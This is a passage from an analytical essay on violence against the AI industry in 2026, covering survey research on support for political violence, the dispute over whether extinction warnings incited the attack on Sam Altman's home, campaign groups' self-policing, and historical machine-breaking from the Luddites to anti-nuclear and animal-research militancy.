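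Surveys find a connection between online activity and approval of violence. Hruschka compared people across countries and found that those who were politically active online were more likely to justify terrorism, while those who took part in conventional civic activism were less likely to. Maese and Ritter found that heavy users of social media were more accepting of political violence. Time online may make people more accepting of violence, or people who already accept it may spend more time online.

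News of an attack may do more than any manifesto to move people to violence. Moreno-Gama reportedly took inspiration from Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing Thompson, and in a podcast interview months before the firebombing had suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives. According to Lubrano, Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that he had to set an example if he wanted others to kill. Some people online cheered the attack on Altman's home. An attacker who hopes for imitators needs an audience like that, even if nobody in it would commit such an attack.

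### What the surveys can and cannot show

The research most directly about fear of technology appeared in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* in 2026. GNET quotes its main finding, "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. In statistics, "robust" usually means that a result survives changes in the analysis, such as allowing for age or income. It doesn't mean the association is large. The finding also concerns support for political violence in general, not for attacks on AI companies specifically.

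*Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a second study, a survey of more than 5,000 adults in four European countries. People who felt that society excluded their group were more likely to endorse political violence. Political alienation, or estrangement from politics, had no link with endorsing violence on its own, but it strengthened or weakened the effect of feeling excluded, depending on its form. Treating "alienated voters" as one dangerous group is therefore a mistake. Some of them may be furious with politics, while others may have lost interest.

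Whether people feel excluded may matter more than whether they really are. *Who supports political violence?* concludes that a sense of unjust victimhood, true or not, is central to support for violence. Veilleux-Lepage similarly holds that a perceived harm can be as dangerous as a real one. In 2020, for example, people in Britain destroyed about 90 mobile phone masts because they falsely believed that 5G signals were connected with COVID-19.

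None of these correlations shows what causes what. If people who fear technology are more likely to approve of violence, their fear may have led them to approve of it. Or people who see violence as normal may also see the world, including machines, as threatening. Depression or too many hours online could also cause both. Researchers can account for some of these possibilities, but only the ones they measured.

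Experiments are better at isolating causes. In a thesis on exclusion and extremism, Knapton reports four experiments in which social exclusion drove people towards radical ideology if they were already sensitive to rejection. This is evidence that exclusion can change opinions, but not that it leads to violence. *Social exclusion in the lives of terrorists (2026)* points out that systematic data on how often exclusion plays a part in terrorists' lives have been scarce.

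### Why nobody can pick out the attackers

Veilleux-Lepage raises an objection to his own theory. If grievances explain violence, there should be far more of it, because hundreds of millions of people live with the anxieties and frustrations he describes, yet by April fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on them. The same objection applies within a single dispute. Abrams (2026) observes in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that many of Gibson's constituents spoke out against the data centre in Indianapolis and only one turned to violence.

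He replies that grievance is necessary for violence but not sufficient. Grievance puts people on the ground floor, and other processes move a few of them up the stairs. The reply works, but it leaves the theory with little power to predict who will become violent, because if half the population meets a necessary condition, it only rules out the other half.

His theory is also hard to prove wrong. He discusses the Kimberly-Clark warehouse fire, which some people wrongly blamed on AI, and accepts that the accused man complained about pay and never mentioned AI. He includes the case anyway because, he says, it has the same structure as the attacks he expects.

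Some arithmetic shows how much the rarity of attackers matters. Suppose 130 million adults in the United States, roughly half the adult population, are worried about AI, and ten of them would carry out an attack. Suppose also that a test far better than any that exists catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else.

| | Would attack | Would not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | about 1.3 million |
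| Not flagged | 0.1 | about 128.7 million |

The test flags about 1.3 million harmless people, some 130,000 for each attacker. A flag does raise the odds that someone is an attacker 99-fold (the 99% catch rate divided by the 1% error rate), but those odds start at about one in 13 million, so they rise only to about one in 130,000.

Even with 1,000 attackers instead of ten, the test would flag about 1,300 harmless people for each attacker. With only ten attackers, one in ten of the flagged people would be a real attacker only if the test wrongly flagged no more than about 90 people out of 130 million. Fear of AI, online activity and a sense of exclusion are much weaker signals than this imaginary test.

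The rarity of attackers also limits what surveys can discover. If there were ten attackers among 130 million people, a random sample of 5,000 would have about one chance in 2,600 of including any of them. Specific information about a person is far more useful. In the alleged White House plot, a suspect's mother called the police.

### Are closed channels the main cause?

Veilleux-Lepage calls the perception that legitimate channels are closed "the single most consistent precondition" for the move from grievance to violence. If he is right, a town that gives its residents a real say over a data centre also protects its officials. Some good evidence supports the claim, but less than his wording implies.

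The closest test comes from Monique Turner of Michigan State University and four colleagues, who analysed a survey of 1,713 American adults conducted over eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election. *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* (Dolan, 2026) describes the survey in detail. Respondents rated their anger about the election season from zero to 100. They also said whether people like them have any say in what the government does, and whether officials care what they think. They then answered questions about undemocratic practices, threats and harassment against opponents, and political violence.

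Among people who felt ignored, support for all three rose steadily with anger. Among those who thought the government listened, moderately angry people were slightly more supportive of violence than calm people, but the angriest were not. Turner suggests that people who expect the system to respond put their anger into voting and organising. Overall tolerance for violence was very low, and the survey measured each person's opinions only once. The anger was about an election, so applying the result to AI is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

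*Political Violence*, a University of California, Davis study that followed the same people from 2022 to 2023, reports that support for violence fell among 19.9% of respondents, rose among 14.2% and stayed the same among the rest. People who said "I gave up on politics" tended to become more supportive, and people whose finances improved tended to become less so. Among those who had already thought violence usually or always justified for at least one aim, no life event was associated with a change in support. Giving people a say may therefore do more to prevent support for violence than to reduce it among people who already hold it, although changes in this smaller group are harder to detect.

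Other research points to different causes. *Populism and support for political violence in the United States*, based on a survey of more than 1,300 people, tested four possible reasons why populists are more supportive of violence. Fear of social and demographic change and a preference for undemocratic rule explained the link. Distrust of political institutions, the reason closest to the idea that people turn violent when official channels are closed to them, did not. In PsyPost's *AI roots out three key predictors of terrorism support*, people who justified terrorism also tended to accept other violence, including wife-beating, and to approve of breaking rules. Such people might be dangerous even where public hearings work well.

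*What Predicts Support for Political Violence?* reanalysed research from 1995 to 2025 and sorted the personal characteristics that predict support into three groups: political identities, psychological traits, and attitudes towards the political system. A belief that political channels are closed would belong in the last group, so it is only one of many possible predictors. The same analysis found that young adults were the most supportive age group across many recent surveys.

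The incidents of 2026 are just as mixed. Saline Township fits the theory best, since the board voted against rezoning and construction went ahead anyway after a settlement. But in Troy the city was still considering the proposal when police arrested a man over threats, and someone made the false emergency call to Amy Drake's home while she was at a meeting about a data centre. In both cases a channel was open. Veilleux-Lepage could fairly answer that the person responsible only had to believe it was closed, but the public record contains almost nothing about what these people believed.

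Russell Lundberg, a professor of security studies, gives a more hopeful example in HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern*. New York's taxi and rideshare drivers, who stood to lose work to driverless cars, campaigned through a union with 28,000 members. The state withdrew a proposal to allow the cars, the city let a testing permit lapse, and the drivers attacked nobody. This suggests that unions can influence policy, but it is weaker evidence that they prevent violence, because most workers without a union don't attack anyone either. Lundberg notes that graduates losing entry-level jobs to AI have almost no organisation behind them, and so far they have protested by booing speakers at graduation ceremonies.

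The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that anger is more likely to go with approval of violence when people feel ignored. Showing that closed channels are the most consistent precondition for actual attacks would require comparing attackers with similar people who were just as angry but stayed peaceful. Veilleux-Lepage, who draws partly on earlier conflicts such as those over nuclear power, says his article is theoretical and does not test hypotheses on representative data. The surveys also do not show whether people who feel ignored never got a hearing, or got one and lost.

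## Do warnings about human extinction encourage violence?

Of the eight incidents described earlier, only the attack on Sam Altman's home has a documented link to fear of extinction. Within two days, people were arguing over whether those who warn that AI could kill everyone had helped cause it. The argument conflates two questions. The first is whether believing that extinction is likely would justify violence, which is a matter of logic and ethics. The second is whether hearing such warnings makes violence more likely, which depends on how people react, including people who reason badly.

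### The dispute after the attack

On 12 April Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote on X that "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, should take a serious look at "what they have helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, blamed nobody by name but asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has long criticised campaigners against AI, argued in an interview for Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence.

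Two groups bore most of this criticism. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns lawfully to halt development of the most advanced AI. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Both condemned the attack and said that Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of it, had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that he joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages, held no role and attended no events. The chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in a statement on 10 April.

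According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), Altman published a blog post on the day of the attack that connected it with a critical New Yorker profile of him. He called the profile "incendiary" but later withdrew the word as a bad choice after a tough day. He also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", while asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

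Platformer's column *Sam Altman's second thoughts* replied that AI executives had themselves made the debate more heated. Its writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If extinction warnings encourage violence, the executives' warnings do too, and the executives have a far larger audience than PauseAI.

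Other critics blamed a different message from the industry. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view of researchers including Yannick Veilleux-Lepage that people become desperate when they keep hearing that AI is inevitable and will upend their lives. In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun does not blame safety campaigners or critical journalists, but thinks violence was a predictable consequence of the more inflammatory rhetoric.

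OpenAI staff disagreed in public. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said some critics' claims were "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on making OpenAI's models reflect human values, objected to lumping all critics together as doomers. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Wolfe softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks.

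None of these people could show what had influenced Moreno-Gama. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, points out in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that PauseAI's language may have affected Moreno-Gama, or he may have sought out PauseAI because he was already afraid. Moreno-Gama's lawyer offers a third explanation, that he was in a mental health crisis. All three could be partly true.

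### From a warning to an attack

Someone who reasons from extinction to violence needs at least four premises:

1. Advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction.
2. Lawful ways of preventing this have failed.
3. Violence would reduce the risk.
4. Violence for this purpose is permissible.

A warning about extinction makes only the first of these four claims. A person can fully accept it and still have no reason to attack anyone if any of the other three is false. Campaigners who expect extinction mostly reject all three.

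Lawful means had hardly been tried by April 2026. When the attack happened, Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has warned of extinction for longer than almost anyone. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he describes telling the sponsors of a proposed American ban on new data centres that a superintelligence built abroad would kill people just as surely. They added a limit on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules, and he writes that he was amazed to have had any effect.

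Abrams points out that democracy is slow and fear of extinction is urgent, so some people may conclude that they have to act themselves. A law that takes four years to pass is no use to someone who expects to die within three. A warning with a short deadline therefore lends some support to the second premise. Companies' conduct also supports it. OpenAI lobbied against a California bill on AI safety standards, which the governor vetoed, and people who see this may doubt Altman when he tells them to trust the democratic process.

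Yudkowsky argues that violence would not reduce the risk of extinction, even for someone with no moral scruples. A ban on superintelligence works only if it holds everywhere, because a data centre in Iceland is as dangerous to an American as one in Texas. If one executive left, his company would replace him, and if one company closed, its competitors would buy its chips. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of people, but would only delay everyone's death slightly. He compares the idea to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would not work however desperate the parent was.

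Even if violence caused a short delay that might give governments time to agree a treaty, it could make the treaty harder to achieve, because a treaty needs the support of the public and politicians, and Yudkowsky expects violence to lose that support. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by a campaigner against AI development, argues that attacks would also give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent and to treat AI mainly as a security matter, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. The essay cites research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan in which non-violent movements succeeded more often than violent ones. It notes that the research covered campaigns for independence or regime change, so the finding may not apply to a dispute about one policy.

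Mowshowitz says violence would be immoral even if it worked. Philosophers who write about self-defence, such as Jeff McMahan and Helen Frowe, generally allow a person to harm an attacker only if the harm is necessary to stop the threat and proportionate to it. As Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, put it, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." They can make a graver harm proportionate, but they can't make a harm necessary if it wouldn't stop the threat.

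Some critics complain that campaigners dwell on whether violence works when they should simply call it wrong. Mowshowitz replies that nearly everyone already agrees it is wrong, so campaigners need to make the practical argument. That fairly explains their emphasis, but a purely practical argument won't persuade a reader who thinks violence would work, so it is safer to say that violence is both wrong and ineffective.

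#### Yudkowsky and force by states

Yudkowsky does support force by governments, and his opponents often cite this as proof that he supports violence. In his 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, he called for an international ban and said governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". People have since misquoted him as calling for data centres in general to be bombed, even with nuclear weapons.

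He distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid from force that they can't. Someone who knows the tax law can pay and be left alone, but nobody can be sure of avoiding a stranger with a grievance. Under his proposed treaty, governments would keep the specialised chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If North Korea, for example, stole chips and built a secret data centre, the other powers would first warn it and, if diplomacy failed, destroy the building with conventional weapons. He thinks nuclear retaliation is unlikely but accepts some risk of it.

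The weak point is the claim that this use of force would be "lawful". A commenter on a repost of the TIME article objected that he knew of no treaty authorising force against a country that had never signed it, unless that country attacked first. Israel's 1981 air strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky's defenders cite as a precedent, broke international law. Shapira hosted a debate in 2026 that centred on the same issue. A reader may well conclude that the policy is reckless, but it is a proposal about what states should do to other states and does not give private people permission to attack anyone.

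#### Where the other premises come from

"A Eulogy for Man", an essay published under Moreno-Gama's name before the attack, contains several of the premises. It predicts conquest by a superior intelligence, a claim common among AI researchers, and blames "a few insecure men at the top". It then says "that choice has already been made for us", which is the second premise. It also asks whether people should just lie back, and praises a "Warrior" who is willing to die and kill for his ideas, which is close to the fourth.

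People who dismiss the risk sometimes also claim that believing in it should lead to violence, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Mowshowitz collected posts in which supporters of AI told worried people that they would be attacking data centres or researchers if they really believed AI threatened extinction, and that they were cowards or frauds if they did not. The writers presumably meant to expose a contradiction, but an unstable reader who does believe in the threat could take such a post literally.

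### What research on rhetoric has found

Whether warnings cause violence is an empirical question, because people can act on premises nobody gave them. The most relevant experiments concern ordinary politics. Before the 2010 midterm elections, the American political scientist Nathan Kalmoe ran three experiments, two with nationally representative samples, which he published in 2014 as *Fueling the Fire*. He showed people the same political advertisements either with mild violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause, or without them. The metaphors increased support for violence against political leaders among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults.

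That result fits the worry about a small, susceptible minority better than the idea that harsh language makes everyone a little more violent. But Kalmoe measured opinions, not behaviour, and an advertisement about fighting for jobs is quite unlike a forecast that AI will kill everyone, which can be frightening without any violent metaphors.

Condemnations of violence seem to help somewhat. Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason tested them for their book *Radical American Partisanship* (2022), and people who read a message from Joe Biden or Donald Trump rejecting violence became less approving of it. But both men had tens of millions of loyal supporters. The head of PauseAI has far less authority, especially over someone who thinks PauseAI is too timid.

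How people see their opponents also matters. PsyPost's *New study uncovers psychological roots of partisan violence in the United States* describes research in which average support for specific acts, such as a politically motivated shooting, ranged from about 4% to 10%. The two most consistent predictors of support were a "need for chaos" (a wish to see the existing order collapse) and dehumanisation (seeing the other side as less than human). Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026) reports that many Americans will support aggression or even violence against the person they think is doing the most harm to the country. Both findings are about people who already hate somebody, so they aren't evidence that naming a culprit creates the hatred.

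Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, makes the best case that extinction talk in particular is dangerous. She argues that people who think the end is near may take risks they would otherwise avoid, and that the Islamic State has used visions of the apocalypse to suspend ordinary moral rules. She also cites the Zizians, a cult-like American group whose leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths. The Zizians are an example of what can happen in a small, closed group, but they are weaker evidence about attacks on the AI industry, because the dead included a landlord and a border patrol agent.

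Her own figures also support the opposite view. In a 2022 poll she quotes, nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times, which would be about 100 million adults, and almost none of them did anything violent about it. Similarly, if 27% of registered voters think extinction from AI is likely, as The Argument's poll found, that is more than 40 million people, and prosecutors have accused one man of acting on the belief. Four of the eight incidents arose from local disputes over data centres, where hardly anyone mentions extinction. These figures can't rule out an effect on a very few people, which would be enough to cause attacks, but they do show that the belief alone almost never leads to one.

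### How campaign groups police themselves

PauseAI forbids lawbreaking of any kind, vets its volunteers and moderates its public chat server. Moreno-Gama posted there as "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to a war against machines in the *Dune* novels. On 3 December 2025 he wrote that midnight was close and that it was "time to actually act". According to The Decoder, a moderator replied that the group would ban him if he called for violence. PauseAI banned him only after the attack four months later. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as the group normally does with a banned user, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might want them.

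It is hard to say that PauseAI should have done more in December. "Time to actually act" could equally mean writing to Congress, and a group that reported every such message to the police would report thousands of harmless people. On Stop AI's forum, he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The moderators told him it would, and he stopped posting. The rule kept violent talk off the forum, but it also meant that nobody there saw what he said next.

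Stop AI had its own crisis five months before the attack. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had belonged to PauseAI until Elmore expelled them for wanting to engage in civil disobedience. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes how the two men bonded over direct action. The group they founded in 2024 had an explicit non-violence policy that covered property as well as people.

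According to a Stop AI statement summarised by City Journal, in November 2025 Kirchner assaulted another member who had refused to let him buy a weapon with the group's money. His statements had also led others to fear he would use the weapon on employees of AI companies. Two days later he disappeared from his flat. Police then received a call about a man making threats near one of OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place. It is unclear whether the man was Kirchner. Nobody was hurt, and Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

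Some of the group's safeguards worked. A member refused to give Kirchner the money, and Stop AI published its fears about him under its own name. The campaigner behind *You can't trust violence* phoned AI companies' security teams to warn them. Other safeguards came late. Stop AI now says it removed both founders in 2025 after "provocative statements regarding violence", although UnHerd reports that Reichstadter left in August amid internal disputes. Yet on the day Kirchner vanished, a press release still called both men "Stop AI defendants" in a trial over the blockade of OpenAI. According to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, the release quoted Kirchner as saying that letting OpenAI develop superintelligence was "equivalent to allowing the murder" of everyone he loved.

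The group's public response was also clumsy. Its statement included the lines "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win". A commenter in the forum discussion *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* thought these lines were badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety.

Expelling members can leave them with fewer restraints, a risk that a code of conduct tends to hide. When PauseAI expelled Kirchner and Reichstadter, it protected its reputation and kept to its rules, but the two men went on to found Stop AI, a group with fewer limits. Kirchner's colleagues there noticed that he had changed. PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful movements, isolated and desperate people would have nobody to restrain them. Kirchner's case gives some support to that argument, but Moreno-Gama's does not, since he had found two non-violent groups and allegedly went ahead anyway.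 Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, rejects the idea that safety campaigners are to blame but says they need to work actively to prevent radicalisation. One way to do that would be to refer members to someone trained to help before expelling them.

### Which wording is more dangerous?

None of the experiments cited here compared different ways of saying that AI could cause extinction, so a judgement about wording has to rest on the four premises, the research on ordinary politics and the words of two troubled men.

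The riskiest statements are probably those that describe the danger as a crime and name the criminal. Kirchner spoke of murder. Moreno-Gama's writings called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" who were "gambling with your future and the lives of your children". If people believe an executive is a mass murderer, attacking him begins to look like defending his victims, which is the fourth premise. Mowshowitz thinks campaigners should stop using "murderer" and "evil", even if they believe the words are accurate, and should not suggest that AI companies brought an attack on themselves.

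Campaigners still have to name people, since a complaint has to reach someone who can act on it. They can say that a company's chief executive opposed a particular safety bill and should support the next one without attacking his character. Harsh wording doesn't show that someone is dangerous. The researcher who left Anthropic in September also spoke of gambling with lives, and that was lawful criticism.

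Telling people that they have no peaceful way left to influence decisions about AI is also dangerous, because it supplies the second premise of the argument for violence. Campaigners do this when they say that all politicians are bought, and companies do it when they say that nothing can stop AI. Surveys have found that anger is linked to approval of violence mainly among people who feel ignored. When a peaceful channel really has closed, as one did in Saline Township, it is more accurate, and probably safer, to say which decision is lost and which court, election or legislature could still make a difference.

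A plain statement of the risk is less dangerous, even if it is very alarming. "If anyone builds this, I expect everyone to die" describes a cause and an effect, and so does an estimate that the chance of extinction is 20%. Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but avoid "doomerism", and much of that is good advice about tone. But a calm, honest estimate of 20% is still terrifying, and people who believe it would have to mislead the public to sound reassuring. When they give the estimate, they can also say what a frightened listener could lawfully do that week and why an attack would not help.

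## Did violence against earlier technologies change policy?

Campaigners who condemn attacks over AI often add that attacks don't work. Earlier conflicts over technology mostly support this claim. But in 1830 English rioters drove threshing machines out of some districts for about ten years, and they may have helped to pass the 1832 Reform Act, which gave them nothing. Whether violence changed anything is therefore a different question from whether it brought the change the attackers wanted.

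### The Luddites, 1811–16

The Luddites complained less about machines than about how employers used them. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire wanted fair piece rates, wages in cash instead of goods, and jobs only for men who had served an apprenticeship. They also wanted employers to stop using wide frames to make cheap, poor-quality stockings.

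Textile workers had tried lawful means, sending mass petitions to Parliament, one supposedly with more than 130,000 signatures. An 1808 inquiry into the weavers' grievances led to nothing useful, and in 1809 Parliament acted against the workers by repealing the ban on unapprenticed labour in the woollen trades. Unions were illegal, and hardly any workers could vote.

In February 1811 some knitters took the wires out of stocking frames near Nottingham and left the wires in churches as security for their employers' good behaviour. When the employers ignored this, a crowd broke about 60 frames in one night in March. A public meeting then resolved to restore the old piece rates, which calmed the dispute for a while. But trade worsened, several later agreements failed because some employers didn't keep to them, and each failure set off more frame-breaking. In November attackers in the village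 of Bulwell destroyed one hosier's wide frames and left his standard ones alone.

In February 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The attacks continued into March and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire, where Luddites murdered a mill owner. The government sent in 12,000 troops, more than the Duke of Wellington had when he began fighting Napoleon's armies in Spain and Portugal (Horn, 2005, *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*). Courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813. Griffin thinks this repression, and mills that had become too strong to storm, effectively ended organised machine-breaking in the cloth trades.

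Machine-breakers won some local delays. After attacks in Wiltshire in 1802, all but the most determined clothiers there waited several years before adopting the new finishing machines. But Parliament moved against the workers. In 1814 it repealed the old apprenticeship laws that they had wanted enforced and ended officials' power to set wages. Parliament legalised unions in 1824 after lobbying by middle-class reformers, passed the first effective factory law in 1833, and gave unions full legal status only in 1871. It is hard to credit these later reforms to the frame-breaking that began in 1811, because they came 13 to 60 years afterwards.

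Horn argues that the outcome of machine-breaking depended on the state as much as on the rioters. French workers broke machines on a large scale in 1789, during the Revolution, and fear of another revolt then discouraged manufacturers from installing machines. The British state was stable enough to protect manufacturers who installed them.

### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, which separated grain from chaff and took away much of the labourers' winter work. The riots spread across southern and eastern England, accompanied by arson and threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". The labourers, who had no vote and no union, demanded higher wages and better poor relief as well as an end to the machines.

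In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added those listed in farming surveys, and matched them with riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% in the others.

That gap alone proves little, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying a machine. So the two economists also compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were only worth using on wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay therefore made a machine less likely, and the economists argue that it had no other effect on riots. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots from 1830 to 1832, but no more unrest before that. This is good evidence that the machines were one cause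 of the riots.

The size of the effect is much less certain. A simple comparison links each machine to about 0.35 extra riots. The soil method gives about 6.5, although the average parish had only 0.3 riots. The soil estimate is probably so high because most machines were never advertised. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had advertised one. If only one machine in nine was recorded, the soil method attributes the effect of nine machines to each recorded one, and the true figure would be nearer 0.7.

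The link between machines and riots was also weaker where labourers could leave for factory jobs. In parishes close to a manufacturing town, it was only a third as strong as in remote ones. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive because they could not use the soil method for it.

Judges sentenced the first machine-breakers to come to trial to four days in jail, though they could have transported them for seven years. Labourers elsewhere took the sentence as a vindication. The authorities then became much harsher. Griffin counts 644 people imprisoned, 505 transported to what is now Tasmania and 19 executed in total.

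Frightened farmers and parishes had raised wages, but many soon cut them again. By 4 December road workers from one Sussex village were marching to complain that their parish had broken its promise. The riots had a longer effect on the use of threshing machines. Farmers who replaced their machines risked arson, and in many districts the machines did not come back into general use until about 1840. Griffin calls this arguably the rioters' greatest success.

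The riots may also have had a large political effect that few rioters sought. At most 3% of English people could vote, and most of the growing industrial cities had no members of Parliament. The Whig party wanted limited electoral reform, and the Tories opposed it. In March 1831 the Whigs' bill got through the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, asked for an election, which became a referendum on the bill.

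Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. After allowing for earlier results and local conditions, they found that each extra riot nearby was associated with a 0.47 percentage point rise in the share of seats won by pro-reform candidates. Riots more than 50 kilometres away made no clear difference. The riots also had no clear association with the results of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them took place, so the areas with riots do not seem to have already favoured reform.

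Aidt and Franck conclude that the riots explain about half of the rise in pro-reform seats between the two elections. By their own figures, though, the riots account for 5.2 points of a 13.7-point rise, or just under two-fifths. Their other methods, one of which uses travelling distance from where the riots began, produce effects two to five times as large, enough to account for the whole rise. Because the estimates vary so much, the safest reading is that the riots helped by an unknown amount.

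Frightened voters chose reform because France had just had a revolution, and giving the vote to more property owners looked like a small concession that could prevent one in England. The Reform Act of 1832 roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population, but left out the farm labourers, most of whom could not vote until 1884. The Whigs who passed the reform had also put down the riots. Two years later the new Parliament made poor relief harsher, the opposite of what the labourers had asked for.

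### Nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s could vote, sue and found parties, but how much they achieved by doing so depended on the country. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared four democracies in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). A "political opportunity structure" is the set of features that make a political system easier or harder for outsiders to influence. Kitschelt looked at how open each state was to new demands and how well it could carry out its own plans.

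| Country | Open to opponents? | Able to carry out its plans? | What opponents mostly did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Worked through parties and a 1980 referendum | Parliament limited the number of reactors and promised to phase them out |
| United States | Yes | Less so | Hearings, lawsuits and state ballots | Stricter rules, delays and cancelled orders |
| West Germany | No | Less so | Site occupations, mass protests and lawsuits | Long stalemate and a new Green party |
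| France | No | Yes | Mass protests, some of them violent | The programme went ahead almost unchanged |

The French case shows how little confrontation can achieve against a determined government. On 31 July 1977 tens of thousands of people marched on Creys-Malville, the site of a new type of reactor, Superphénix. The authorities had banned the march, some of the marchers came prepared to fight, and the police fired grenades. One grenade killed a young teacher, Vital Michalon, and about a hundred other people were hurt. The French anti-nuclear movement never fully recovered, and construction continued. An armed attack on the unfinished plant in 1982 didn't stop it either. After the 1997 election the Greens joined the government, and the new coalition shut down Superphénix, which by then was known for breakdowns and high costs.

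West Germany handled disputes over nuclear plants in different ways. At Wyhl, in the south-west, police cleared an occupied building site in February 1975, and many thousands of people peacefully took it back. A court suspended the work, the state government negotiated an end to the occupation, and the reactor was never built. At Brokdorf, in the north, police and demonstrators fought repeatedly from 1976 onwards, and the reactor opened in 1986. In 1979 the state of Lower Saxony invited critical scientists from several countries to a public hearing on a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Gorleben. Soon afterwards the state's premier dropped the plant as politically impossible.

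These contrasts suggest, but don't prove, that early engagement worked better than force at keeping the peace and settling the dispute. The Gorleben hearing opened in the same week as the Three Mile Island accident and a huge peaceful demonstration in the state capital, either of which could have affected the outcome. The contrasts do show that a country's constitution isn't the whole explanation. The sociologist Dieter Rucht, who studied the American, French and West German conflicts, similarly thought Kitschelt's scheme too simple to account for such a variety of groups and tactics.

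*The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparison of public opinion, protest and Green parties across countries, argues that neither a critical public nor large protests were enough to turn policy against nuclear power. Opponents also needed support within the political system, such as from a court, a state premier or a coalition partner.

The one exception is the Lemóniz nuclear plant in the Spanish Basque Country. The armed separatist group ETA killed several people connected with the plant, including two senior engineers. Work stopped in 1982, and the plant never opened. ETA's campaign clearly contributed to this, but Lemóniz also faced mass peaceful opposition. When a new Spanish government halted the project for good in 1984, it also halted unfinished reactors in regions where ETA had attacked nobody. ETA was also a large underground organisation fighting for independence, which it did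 not win despite killing people for decades more.

### Animal research in Britain

Britain has regulated experiments on animals since 1876, so opponents of animal research have had an existing legal framework they could try to change. The most important reform, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act of 1986, required officials to weigh the animals' likely suffering against the likely benefit before licensing a project. A coalition of vets, scientists and moderate welfare campaigners had drawn up many of the proposals behind it. In the late 1990s the government stopped licensing tests of cosmetics on animals.

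Militants wanted to end animal experiments, and some had been attacking laboratories since the 1970s. Intimidation peaked in the early 2000s with a campaign against the testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences, its staff and the firms that dealt with it. In 2004 the University of Cambridge abandoned a planned primate research centre, partly because of the cost of security, and in 2005 intimidation led a family that bred guinea pigs for laboratories to announce that it would stop.

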